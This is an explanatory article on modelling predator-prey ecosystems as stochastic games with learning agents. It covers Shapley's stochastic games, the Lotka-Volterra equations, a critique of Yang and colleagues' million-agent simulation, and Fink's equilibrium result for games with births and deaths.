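# Predator-prey ecosystems as stochastic games with learning agents

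## What is a stochastic game, and how can it describe predators and prey?

In a predator-prey ecosystem, animals of one species live by eating animals of another. Since the 1920s mathematicians have described such ecosystems with equations for the numbers of predators and prey. A stochastic game, or Markov game, describes them in more detail by treating each animal as a player. At every step all the players act simultaneously. Their actions, together with chance, determine the next situation, and each player receives a payoff, a number that measures how well the step went for that player. In the work covered here, the players are learning agents, which are computer programs that start by acting more or less at random and change their behaviour to increase their own long-run payoff.

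Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined the model for two players as a piece of pure mathematics. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. In Shapley's version, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game*, one player's gain equals the other's loss, and every step carries some chance of ending the game, whatever the players do. That chance keeps the total payoff finite. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, shows that if no single payoff exceeds M and the chance of stopping is always at least s, neither player can expect to win or lose more than M/s in total. With payoffs of at most 1 and a one-in-ten chance of stopping, the limit is 10.

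Shapley proved that each player in such a game has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current situation, not on how the players got there. His proof also gives a method of calculation, which starts with a guessed value for every situation. It then treats each situation as a small one-off game, in which the payoff for a pair of moves includes the guessed value of wherever those moves may lead. Solving these games gives better guesses for the next round. Each round multiplies the largest error by 1 − s or less, so with s = 0.1, about 22 rounds cut the error to a tenth.

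Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, relied on the Markov decision process, which is a stochastic game with one player. It treats everyone else as part of an environment that never adapts. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman called this view solipsistic and introduced stochastic games to the field as a remedy.

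### Two wolves and a deer

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) gives the definition of a stochastic game that most work on learning agents uses. A very small ecosystem is enough to illustrate its six parts.

| Part | Meaning | Two wolves and one deer |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Everyone who acts | Wolf A, wolf B and the deer |
| States | Every situation that can arise | The cell each animal occupies on a grid of three rows and three columns, and whether the deer is alive |
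| Actions | What each player can do | Move north, south, east or west, or stay |
| Transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′) | The chance that state s′ follows state s when the players take the joint action a | All animals move at once; if a wolf and the deer enter the same cell, or try to swap cells, the deer dies with probability 0.8 |
| Payoffs, one function per player | What each player gains from the step | Each wolf gets 1 for a kill; the deer gets 0.1 for each step it survives |
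| Discount factor, γ | The number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff for each step it lies in the future | 0.9 |

The grid allows 729 states with a live deer and 81 with a dead one. When the deer is alive, the three animals have 125 possible joint actions in each state.

In one possible state, the deer stands in the middle of the north row, wolf A is in the corner to its west, and wolf B is in the middle of the east column. Wolf A lunges east. The deer dies with probability 0.8 if it stays put or tries to slip past wolf A, so it should run either east into the free corner or south into the centre. Wolf B can step into either of those cells, but has to choose without seeing the deer's move. If the deer runs south and wolf B steps west, they meet in the centre. The transition function then gives probability 0.8 to the state where the deer is dead, 0.2 to the state where the animals are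 in the same cells but the deer is alive, and 0 to every other state. If the deer runs east while wolf B steps west, the deer escapes for certain.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, based on what the agent observes. In the grid example, a deer that always runs south from this position is easy prey for a wolf that has learned the habit, so the deer should randomise, as a player does in rock-paper-scissors. Considering this one step alone, the deer does best to run east or south with equal probability, and wolf B does best to guess east or south with equal probability. The deer then dies four times in ten.

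Payoffs arrive over many steps, so an agent needs a way to add them up. The usual sum is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the payoff now, r₁ the payoff one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a kill now counts as 1 and a kill three steps from now counts as 0.729. A deer that no wolf ever catches earns 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1. The weights in the bracket add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so researchers say such an agent has an effective horizon of about ten steps. Littman also interprets the discount factor as the probability that the game continues after the current move. Under this interpretation, γ = 0.9 gives Shapley's game with a one-in-ten chance of stopping. An agent could instead maximise its average payoff per step, but for this case Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, assume that play can get from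 any state to any other. That assumption fails if a species can die out for good.

### What counts as a solution

No wolf has a best policy in the abstract, since the best way to hunt depends on how the deer runs. Game theorists therefore look for a set of policies that fit each other. A stationary Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, each depending only on the current state, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Write Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for player i's expected return when that player follows πᵢ and everyone else follows π₋ᵢ. The starred policies form an equilibrium if, from every starting state and for every player i,

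Vᵢ(πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*) for every alternative policy πᵢ.

Shapley's proof covered two players with exactly opposed interests. Wolves and deer are a general-sum game, in which one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. A kill gives the two wolves a total of 2, while the deer loses at most the return of 1 it could still have earned. The wolves also share an interest with each other. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) credits the mathematician Fink with extending the existence result to many players and general sums. It also proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary one-shot game, and computer scientists doubt that any fast general method exists for that problem.

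A game can have several equilibria, so knowing that one exists doesn't tell us which one the players will reach. Suppose two wolves catch a deer only if one drives it from the west while the other waits in the east. Wolf A driving and wolf B waiting is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't select between them, and if each wolf has learned a different one, both will drive or both will wait.

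The definition of a stochastic game lets every player see the whole state, which is harmless on nine cells but unrealistic in a forest. In a partially observable game, each agent instead receives an observation, such as the contents of the cells nearby. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) treats partial observability as a separate kind of problem with its own challenges. A short-sighted deer cannot tell whether a wolf beyond its view is to the east or the west, so it must either remember where it last saw the wolf or do the same thing in both cases. Bowling and Veloso showed with a counterexample that limits on agents can leave a game with no equilibrium. So in most simulated ecosystems, where animals see only their surroundings, there may be no equilibrium for the learners to find.

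### How an agent learns, and why its world keeps changing

Trying every policy is infeasible even on the small grid. A wolf with five actions in each of 810 states has 5⁸¹⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 567 digits. The wolf can instead learn from reward, improving a table of estimates one step at a time.

In Q-learning, the best-known method, the agent keeps an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. Suppose the agent takes that action, receives payoff r and lands in state s′. It then updates the entry:

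Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose wolf B's entry for stepping west in the position above is 0.50 and α is 0.1. Wolf B steps west, the deer escapes east, and the payoff is 0. The best entry in the new state is 0.80, so the experience is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, and the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.522. The entry rises even though wolf B caught nothing, because the step led to a state with a high best entry. Through repeated updates like this, the payoff from a kill raises the entries for the earlier moves that led to it.

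For a single agent in a fixed world, these estimates provably converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. In larger worlds, a neural network usually replaces the table, and many methods adjust the policy directly, but the agent still learns from the return.

The proof breaks down when the other players also learn. Suppose that over many repetitions of the game the deer at first runs south nine times in ten. When wolf B steps west, the deer then dies with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and wolf B's table comes to reflect that. The deer learns in turn, and soon runs east nine times in ten. The same step from the same state now kills it with probability 0.08. The rules of the game haven't changed, but the transition probabilities that wolf B faces have, because they are an average over whatever the other animals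 currently do. Wong and colleagues call this the moving-target problem.

Littman showed in a small experiment that success under these conditions can be misleading. Two players competed for a ball on a grid of four rows and five columns, and each learned for a million steps. A Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner won 76.3% of its games against a hand-programmed opponent. Littman then froze that policy and trained a new challenger to beat it, and the frozen policy won none of its games. Q-learning looks for policies that never randomise, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. Littman's own algorithm, minimax-Q, chooses the randomised policy with the best worst case, and its stronger version won 37.5% of its games in the same test. Its guarantee holds only for two players with opposed interests, so it does not apply to a forest with several wolves.

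A weaker result applies more widely. Bowling and Veloso note that if agents each learn a best response to the others and their strategies stop changing, those strategies must form a Nash equilibrium. But Q-learners' strategies may never stop changing. On the grid, for example, wolf B can keep learning to block the exit that the deer has just learned to avoid.

### The equations of Lotka and Volterra

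The standard predator-prey model in ecology has no players. Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, took up the problem because of Umberto D'Ancona, who was studying the fish markets of the upper Adriatic. The share of sharks and their relatives in the catch had risen during the First World War, when there was little fishing. Volterra acknowledged that Alfred Lotka had published the same equations in 1925, and they are now called the Lotka-Volterra model.

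Let N be the number of prey and P the number of predators. The Lotka-Volterra equations give the rate at which each changes:

dN/dt = bN − kNP

dP/dt = cNP − mP

Without predators, the prey multiply at rate b, and predators without food die off at rate m. The number of encounters is proportional to the product NP, so doubling the number of either deer or wolves doubles the encounters. The constant k sets how many prey are killed in those encounters, and c sets how many new predators the encounters support.

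The populations hold steady when both rates are zero. The first equation factors into N(b − kP), which vanishes at P = b/k. The second factors into P(cN − m), which vanishes at N = m/c. The equilibrium is therefore

N\* = m/c and P\* = b/k.

An example in *A straightforward method to compute average stochastic oscillations from data samples* has b = 10, k = 0.01, c = 0.02 and m = 100, which gives an equilibrium of 5,000 prey and 1,000 predators. The equilibrium number of prey depends on the predators' constants, and the number of predators depends on the prey's. Fishing removes both species, so it lowers b and raises m, and the equilibrium then has more prey and fewer predators. When fishing stops, the equilibrium shifts back toward more predators and fewer prey, which explains D'Ancona's observations of sharks.

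Away from the equilibrium the two numbers chase each other. Plentiful prey feed a growing number of predators, the predators eat the prey down and then starve, and the prey recover. To see what fixes the size of these swings, divide the second equation by the first, collect the terms in P on one side and those in N on the other, and integrate. The result is a quantity that never changes as the populations move:

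V = cN − m ln N + kP − b ln P

V is smallest at the equilibrium and grows in every direction away from it, like height in a bowl. The starting numbers fix the value of V, and the populations then cycle for ever at that value. In the example, 5,000 prey and 500 predators start a cycle in which the predators range between 500 and about 1,760. Starting with 250 predators makes them range between 250 and about 2,590. Neither cycle shrinks towards the equilibrium. Volterra drew the cycles as closed curves lying one within another. A population stays on the curve where it began until a disturbance, such as a hard winter, moves it to a different one.

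### What the game adds

Volterra interpreted the constants attached to encounters as measures of the prey's ability to defend itself and the predators' means of attack. His equations hold these abilities fixed, but in the game they result from what the animals do. When the deer on the grid changed its habit, the chance of a kill fell from 0.72 to 0.08, although neither animal had become faster or stronger. In the equations, this corresponds to a ninefold fall in k for that encounter, and k sets the number of predators at equilibrium. Unlike the equations, a game with learning agents can therefore show whether the animals' own choices shift the balance between the species, and in which direction.

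Populations in the game are also whole numbers. Volterra assumed that a population could be any positive number, that births and deaths happen continuously, and that all members of a species are alike, so in his model prey can fall to a thousandth of an animal and still recover. On the grid, a run of bad luck can kill the last deer. Animals on the grid also have locations, so wolves can be plentiful in one corner and absent from another, whereas using the product NP means assuming that every wolf is equally likely to meet every deer.

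These additions make the model harder to analyze. Three lines of algebra give the equilibrium of the Lotka-Volterra equations and the shape of every cycle. Researchers can seldom do the same for a game with hundreds of learning animals, so they run simulations and count the animals. Their results depend on the grid, payoffs and learning method they choose.

### The pursuit task

The game of two wolves and a deer is a pursuit task, a benchmark in which a fixed team of predators must catch prey and the episode then ends. It is not yet an ecosystem, because the wolves never go hungry and no animal is ever born. Births and deaths are awkward to model with a fixed list of players, though there are ways to do it.

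Many machine-learning researchers also call the pursuit task "predator-prey", which causes confusion. Wong and colleagues mention "predator games" alongside the video game Pong as typical subjects of research on learning agents. Researchers use the pursuit task mainly to test cooperation, such as whether predators with limited sight can learn to surround a target. They measure how often or how quickly the team succeeds, then reset the game. In this reference, a predator-prey game is a stochastic game in which the numbers of predators and prey can change through births and deaths.

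A pursuit task and a predator-prey game reward different behaviour. Predators that never miss have solved the pursuit task, and a discount factor below 1 makes earlier catches worth more. In a predator-prey game, equally skilled predators can eat all the prey within a few generations and then starve.

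## What does one complete predator-prey game look like, from rules to results?

In *An Empirical Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) built a world where predators can starve and prey can breed. They explicitly defined it as a stochastic game with an infinite horizon, meaning it has no fixed last step. Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas (2020), in *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem*, credit that work as the first large-scale study of predator-prey populations with deep reinforcement learning, where the learners are neural networks.

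The team wanted to know whether animals that each pursue their own reward would produce the regular cycles of the Lotka-Volterra model, and reported in 2017 that they did. Later researchers have re-examined the result, partly because the team drew conclusions that its controls did not fully test.

### The rules

The world is a map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with predators, prey and obstacles scattered at random. At every step, each predator chooses one of nine actions. It can move forward, backward, left or right, rotate left or right, stand still, join a group, or leave its group. The simulation ignores impossible choices, such as walking off the map or joining a second group.

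A predator sees a rectangle of cells ahead of it and to both sides. For each visible cell it receives five numbers. Three form a colour that distinguishes predators, prey, obstacles and empty ground, one marks members of the predator's own group, and one gives the health of any animal there. In the team's released code, *1m agents*, the rectangle extends five cells ahead and five to the side by default, but the published runs may have used other settings.

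Every predator starts with health 1.0 and loses 0.01 per step, so one that never eats dies after 100 steps. Eating restores health, and a predator can eat any amount, so it can store food for later. Prey never go hungry and die only when predators catch them.

Each prey stands at the centre of a square capture area. The capture radius sets the size of the square, and the default radius of 7 gives 15 by 15 cells. The capture threshold is the number of group members that must be inside the square before the group can take the prey, and its default is 3. If several groups qualify, the largest one takes the prey, its members share it equally, and the other hunters get nothing.

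The simulation removes caught prey and starved predators and adds newborns. Prey breed at a fixed rate, 0.006 or 0.01 per animal per step in the main experiment, so 5,000 prey at the lower rate produce 30 young in a step. Predators also breed at a fixed rate, 0.001 by default. Animals do not choose to breed, because breeding is not one of the nine actions.

Yang and colleagues define the game by its states, actions, transition function, rewards, discount factor and starting positions. These nearly match the parts of the game of two wolves and a deer, but the definition has no list of players, which keeps changing in this world. The team also calls the transition function deterministic, which is not quite right, because a predator that chooses to join a group enters a random one of the groups it can see.

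The default discount factor is 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of ten steps. A predator at full health takes 100 steps to starve, and a payoff that far away is discounted to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its value. A well-fed predator therefore gives almost no weight to the danger of starving. Death comes within its effective horizon only when its health falls to about 0.1.

### One hunt

Yang and colleagues illustrate the rules with an example. Predators 2, 3 and 4 form one group, predators 5 and 6 form another, and all five are inside the capture area of the same prey. Suppose that two predators are enough to catch the prey and that the total reward is 1. Both groups are large enough, but the larger one wins, so predators 2, 3 and 4 each receive 1/3 and predators 5 and 6 receive nothing. If the larger group had been elsewhere, predators 5 and 6 would have received 1/2 each.

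Each member of a pair gets a larger share of a catch than each member of a trio, but the pair loses every prey that a trio also reaches. If a larger group also reaches a fraction q of the pair's prey, each member of the pair gets an average of ½ × (1 − q) per prey the pair reaches. Each member of a trio that never meets a larger group gets 1/3. The two amounts are equal when q = 1/3, so an agent does better in the trio if larger groups contest more than a third of the pair's prey.

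In the team's scene, predator 5 soon starves. Suppose it had met the trio two steps before the catch, with 0.03 of its health left. It could have left its partner on the first step and chosen to join a group on the second. If the simulation then placed it with the trio, all four would share the prey and earn 1/4 each, down from 1/3 for the original three. None of the nine actions would let the trio keep predator 5 out.

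With the default threshold of 3, a pair can never catch the prey, so a third member raises each member's payoff from 0 to 1/3. A fourth member lowers it to 1/4, so adding one is worthwhile only if a rival group is near.

With these defaults, catching prey depends less on chasing than it does in a pursuit task, and much of what a predator has to learn is when to be in a group. When 10,000 predators share a million cells, the 225 cells of a capture area contain 2.25 predators on average. If the predators are placed at random, about 39% of prey have at least three predators in range before anyone moves. A predator can even share in the capture of prey it can't see, because the capture area extends seven cells from the prey and the predator sees only five.

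### One network for every predator

All the predators share a single neural network, which replaces the Q-table from the grid example. Its inputs are what a predator sees and an identity vector, a list of five numbers unique to that predator. It has two hidden layers of 32 units each, and its nine outputs estimate the return from each of the nine actions. A predator usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability 0.1 it acts at random to keep exploring.

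After every step, each predator contributes one experience: what it saw, what it did, the reward it received and what it saw next. The simulation then uses all these experiences to apply the Q-learning update to the shared network. With 10,000 predators, the shared network learns from 10,000 experiences per step, whereas separate networks would learn from one each. Yang and colleagues say that this sharing makes learning feasible for a million agents, and they justify it biologically by noting that members of a species inherit the same characteristics. The analogy is loose, because a predator born late in the simulation hunts as skilfully on its first step as older predators do, and no skill disappears when a predator dies.

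The identity vectors are meant to let predators behave differently. Without them, two predators with the same view would always rank their actions in the same order. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) later measured how well identities do this in shared networks, using 16 agents in a game that rewards agents for choosing different actions. Separate networks scored 0.64 on average, a shared network with identities scored 0.13, and a shared network without them scored 0.06. The researchers traced the shared networks' low scores to interference, in which an update that would make one agent act differently conflicts with the updates for the others. When the game instead rewarded agents for choosing the same action, a shared network without identities scored a perfect 1.00 and separate networks scored 0.07.

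Tessera and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and much simpler games, so their figures don't apply directly to the predators. Still, their results cast doubt on whether five extra inputs made each predator behave very differently from the others. Yang's team did not test its world without the identity vectors.

The network also learns only from the current step, which was an unusual choice. Standard deep Q-learning stores many past experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives two reasons for this. An agent's successive experiences are similar, and random sampling breaks up that similarity. Random sampling also keeps the agent out of feedback loops in which it visits one part of the world, learns only about that part, and so keeps visiting it.

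Yang and colleagues gave three reasons for doing without the buffer:

- Old experiences mislead when the other agents are learning too. An experience stored thousands of steps ago records what happened when the other predators hunted differently, which is the moving-target problem again.
- Thousands of predators in different places already supply varied experiences at every step, so there is little resemblance to break up.
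- No single predator's decisions dominate the sample, which makes feedback loops unlikely.

Later work on Q-learning supports much of this reasoning. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) trained agents on fresh experiences from many parallel copies of a game, without a large replay buffer, and training remained stable. Adding a buffer of a million experiences gave the same final performance but made training take about six times as long. They also note that a buffer must store every agent's observations, which can fill a typical 10-gigabyte graphics processor when there are 20 or more agents. At the default field of view, the observations of two million predators would take about 2.6 gigabytes per step.

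The parallel games of Gallici and colleagues, however, run independently, and their networks include a normalisation step that the researchers found important for stability. The predators all live in one world. When prey become scarce, they become scarce for nearly every predator, so the whole batch of experiences comes from hungry predators. Using many agents removes the resemblance between one predator's successive steps, but not the resemblance between predators living through the same shortage.

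### The population experiment

For its main experiment, the team put 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on the map and counted both species over time. It ran the experiment with prey birth rates of 0.006 and 0.01, starting the second setting with predators trained in the first. Only the predators learned, and according to Yamada and colleagues, the prey moved at random.

In both settings the two populations rose and fell in turn. Plotted against each other, they traced loops, which became steadier as the predators learned. The team then fitted the Lotka-Volterra equations to the curves. The table gives the four fitted constants (b for prey births, k for kills, c for predator growth from prey, and m for predator deaths). Its last three rows are derived from these constants.

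| | Prey birth rate 0.006 | Prey birth rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted b | 0.0067 | 0.0086 |
| Fitted k | 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.57 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fitted c | 6.11 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fitted m | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Equilibrium prey, m/c | about 1,640 | about 1,270 |
| Equilibrium predators, b/k | about 17,900 | about 24,100 |
| Length of a small cycle, 2π/√(bm) | about 2,400 steps | about 2,000 steps |

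At equilibrium, predators outnumber prey by about 11 to 1 in the first setting and 19 to 1 in the second, the reverse of what we usually expect. This is possible under the rules only if each catch provides a lot of food. In each step of the first setting, 17,900 predators lose a total of 179 units of health, and 1,640 prey have about ten young. Newborn predators add some health, but each prey caught must still supply roughly fifteen times a predator's starting health.

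The fitted m also supports this. A death rate of 0.001 per step means that, with no prey, about 90% of the predators would still be alive after 100 steps. Yet a predator that starts at health 1.0 and never eats is dead by then. Large stores of food could explain the difference. If so, the 100-step limit matters mainly for predators that have never made a catch, and the cycles depend heavily on how much food the designers put into each prey.

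The settings differed only in the prey's birth rate, which allows another check on the constants. In the Lotka-Volterra model, raising that rate by two-thirds should raise b by two-thirds and leave the other three constants unchanged. The equilibrium number of predators would then rise by two-thirds and the number of prey would stay the same. In the fitted model, b rose by only 28%, while c rose by 55% and m by 20%. The equilibrium number of predators rose by 35% and that of prey fell by 23%.

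Learning could explain part of this. A hunting policy that changes with conditions can shift c and k, which are constants in the Lotka-Volterra model. But the fit could simply be inaccurate. The rules set the birth rate directly, yet the fitted b is 12% above it in the first setting and 14% below it in the second. Yang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor a measure of how well the fitted curves match the simulated ones, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

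Loops alone don't distinguish the Lotka-Volterra model from other predator-prey models that also cycle. In the Lotka-Volterra model, the size of the cycle depends on the starting populations. The team could have tested for this by releasing the same predators into worlds with different starting populations, but it describes only one starting point.

### How far do the predators lag behind?

Yang and colleagues describe the timing of the cycles in two incompatible ways. They write that the predators lag the prey by 90 degrees, or a quarter of a cycle, but explain this as the crest of one curve lining up with the trough of the other, which happens at a lag of 180 degrees, or half a cycle.

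The equations settle which of the two the model predicts, at least for small swings. Let x be the number of prey above equilibrium and y the number of predators above equilibrium. When both are small, their product is negligible, and the equations reduce to:

dx/dt = −(km/c) y

dy/dt = (cb/k) x

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²x/dt² = −bm x, because k and c cancel. This is the equation of a pendulum making small swings, and each full swing takes 2π/√(bm) steps. The prey peak when dx/dt = 0, which by the first equation means y = 0, so the predators are then at their equilibrium number. The predators are still increasing at that moment, because x is positive, and they peak a quarter of a cycle later, when the prey are back at equilibrium and falling.

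The Lotka-Volterra model therefore predicts a lag of 90 degrees, or about 600 steps in the first setting. If the crests of one population met the troughs of the other, the peaks would be about 1,200 steps apart, and the simulation would disagree with the model on the feature that the team cites as evidence of agreement. The conference version, *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2018), uses the same wording.

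### The control without learning

Yang and colleagues made three changes to see whether the cycles would continue. In one, they raised the prey's birth rate, and the predators adjusted after a while. In another, they added a second kind of prey that a lone predator could catch, and all three populations cycled together.

The team then took predators trained with a prey birth rate of 0.006, froze their network so they could no longer learn, and put them in the world with a birth rate of 0.01. The cycles vanished, the prey multiplied without limit, and the predators died out. At 1% growth per step, 5,000 unhunted prey double about every 70 steps and would cover a million cells in about 530 steps. According to the team, the frozen policy no longer suited what the predators saw, and prey filled so much of the map that predators could hardly form a valid group, so they starved.

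The team concluded from this that individual intelligence is the key to the ordered cycles. But the frozen predators had already learned to hunt, in a world where prey bred more slowly. The experiment therefore shows that continued learning helped predators cope with faster-breeding prey. It doesn't show whether a population needs learning, or any skill at all, to cycle.

Two other controls would have tested that directly. The team could have frozen the network and left the predators in the world where they had trained. Cycles there would have shown that cycles can persist without further learning once the predators can hunt. The team could also have used predators that acted at random from the start. Later researchers tried random animals in their own worlds. Yamada and colleagues found disordered cycles, and Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven (2026), in *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models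 Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, obtained regular ones after tuning the rules for energy, birth and death.

The rules of the 2017 world also shape its population dynamics more than the team's summary suggests. Yang and colleagues describe the dynamics as "driven only by each agent's individual self interest", but the designers set one of the four Lotka-Volterra constants, b, directly when they chose the prey's birth rate. The predators' birth rate and the pace of hunger largely determine m. Learning acts mainly through k and c, which describe how often predators catch prey and how much they gain from it.

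Only the predators learn in this game. The prey move at random, so the predators never face prey that have learned to flee. This may affect the results, as Q-learning studies reviewed in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) suggest that learning by predators tends to stabilise an ecosystem, while learning by prey often sets off oscillations.

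### Sheep and rabbits

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues studied when predators hunt in groups. The predators, which the team compares to tigers, could catch a rabbit alone but needed a group to catch a sheep. The team made the predators unable to die so that changes in their number would not affect their tendency to form groups.

Whenever the number of rabbits or sheep fell below a set level, the team released a batch of the other. It tracked the proportion of predators hunting in groups. Right after a release of rabbits, this proportion dropped to nearly zero. It crept up again as the predators ate the rabbits, jumped soon after the release of sheep, and settled at a new level. The team saw the same pattern with 10,000 predators on the usual map and with 2 million on a map of 10,000 by 10,000 cells.

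This pattern is unsurprising given the payoffs. Suppose a sheep and a rabbit each give a reward of 1, and three predators share a sheep. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rabbit that a lone predator will catch in ten steps is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 now, slightly more than a 1/3 share of a sheep caught immediately. If the catch takes eleven steps, the rabbit is worth only 0.31, less than the share of the sheep. So a predator does better alone when rabbits are plentiful and in a group when they are rare.

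A larger group that reached the same rabbit would take it from the lone hunter, but the default capture radius for rabbits is only 2. At the density of the smaller run, the capture area around a rabbit contains 0.25 predators on average, compared with 2.25 around a sheep, so hunters rarely compete for the same rabbit.

Yang and colleagues interpret the swings as predators adapting their strategy together, and as turning selfish rather than altruistic when rabbits arrive, but the data don't establish either claim. Joining a group to catch a sheep is as selfish as chasing a rabbit alone, since a lone predator gets nothing from a sheep. The predators also may not have needed to learn anything new at each release. If the two kinds of prey look different to them, one fixed policy of joining a group on seeing sheep and leaving it on seeing rabbits would produce the same swings. A run with a frozen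 network could have shown whether new learning was needed, but the team reports no such run here.

The hunting groups are simple. A predator joins one by choosing an action from a menu, and the group succeeds if enough members are within range. Unlike in some other studies of group hunting, the predators do not have to surround the prey or take on different roles.

The grouping experiment is also the only one with a million agents or more. The population cycles came from a world that started with 15,000 animals, and the fitted equilibria imply about 19,500 in one setting and 25,400 in the other. The two-million-agent grouping run had no predator births or deaths, so it provides no evidence that cycles appear at that scale. Readers of the three-page 2018 version could easily miss this, because Yang and colleagues kept "million-agent" in the title and mentioned the grouping result in the abstract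 but reported only the population cycles in the body.

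## How can a game with a fixed list of players have births and deaths?

The definition of a stochastic game includes a fixed list of players, but in an ecosystem the list would have to grow with every birth and shrink with every death. Yang and colleagues left the list out of their definition, which is enough for running a simulation. But a Nash equilibrium is defined over every player on the list, and a list written at step 0 does not include a fawn born at step 500.

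The usual repair is to write a list that already includes the fawn. Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026), in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for games in which agents can create other agents. The construction has five steps:

1. List every agent that could ever be alive, I = {1, …, N}.
2. Define an alive function L, which gives the set L(s) of agents that are alive in state s. The state must therefore record who is alive.
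3. Give each living agent its usual actions, and give every other agent a single action, "do nothing".
4. Let the probabilities of the next state depend only on what the living agents do.
5. Pay 0 to every agent that is not alive.

The result is an ordinary stochastic game with N players. A birth is a transition from state s to a state s′ where L(s′) contains an agent that L(s) does not, and a death is the reverse. The game's transition function gives the probabilities of both.

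Suppose the list has places for three wolves and three deer on the three-by-three grid. Each animal is either in one of nine cells or not alive, which makes ten possibilities, so the game has 10⁶ states. If only wolves 1 and 2 and deer 1 are alive, and each can move in four directions, stay or breed, they have 6³ = 216 joint actions, while the other three animals have nothing to decide. If deer 1 breeds, deer 2 is in one of the cells in the next state and has six actions of its own from then on.

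Researchers had already used part of this idea to study teams whose members come and go. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) models such teams as *open stochastic Bayesian games*, in which the transition function draws the next state and the next set of agents together. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) takes that set from a finite list of possible agents. The newcomers arrive from outside, however, and a learner has to cope with whichever agents arrive. Sharma and colleagues instead made the creation of an agent an action that another agent chooses. *PLATO* (2026) starts from a model in which a generator function turns the current game into a new one when the set of tasks changes, and extends that model to changing sets of agents.

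### What the population ceiling does

The length of the list, N, is the maximum population. In the game of Sharma and colleagues, an agent's attempt to create another has no effect when N agents are alive. When fewer are alive, the attempt brings the lowest-numbered idle agent to life.

A fixed list of players puts a ceiling on the population, but the ceiling has no effect if the list has a place for every animal the world can hold. A grid of 21 by 21 cells with at most one animal per cell, for example, never needs more than 441 places. A lower ceiling can change the ecology, because births fail when the list is full, regardless of how much food there is. In the Lotka-Volterra example that starts with 5,000 prey and 500 predators, the predators peak at about 1,760. A ceiling of 1,500 predators would cut off that peak and leave fewer predators to reduce the prey population. A researcher who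 reports population cycles therefore needs to show that the populations stayed below the ceiling.

A high ceiling has a cost too. On the small grid, each extra place on the list multiplies the number of states by ten.

### Why an equilibrium still exists

The construction lets Sharma and colleagues use a theorem from Fink (1964), *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, which proved that every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary Nash equilibrium. Fink let the set of actions depend on the state, so the proof already covers an agent whose only action in some states is to do nothing.

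Fink's argument, restated here with payoffs instead of costs, starts from an arbitrary set of policies x, one for each player:

- Hold everyone else to x and ask how well one player could do. The best achievable values solve an equation in which each state's value is today's payoff plus the discounted value of what follows. Putting a guess into this equation shrinks its error by at least the discount factor, as in Shapley's method, so the equation has exactly one solution.
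- Collect all the policies that achieve these values. If two policies are best replies to x, any mixture of them is too, because in each state a player's expected payoff is an average over its own action probabilities.
- Best replies also cannot jump as x changes. If a sequence of policy sets approaches x, and their best replies approach some y, then y is a best reply to x.

A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani states that under these conditions some x is a best reply to itself. Every player is then doing as well as it can against the others, so x is an equilibrium. To return to the game with births, Sharma and colleagues ignore the policies of agents that are not alive.

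The proof never assumes that a living agent stays alive, so it also covers games with deaths. It does need the ceiling on the number of agents. Fink remarks that the result still holds for a countably infinite set of states if the payoffs are bounded, but the number of players stays finite throughout.

The theorem also has a gap. Sharma and colleagues state it for games in which agents may see only part of the state, but in Fink's game every player knows the state before choosing, and the equilibrium policies in the 2026 proof depend on the whole state. The proof therefore establishes an equilibrium only for animals that see the whole state. Bowling and Veloso's counterexample still applies to animals that see only part of it, including the predators in the team's own experiments, which see a window of 11 by 11 cells.

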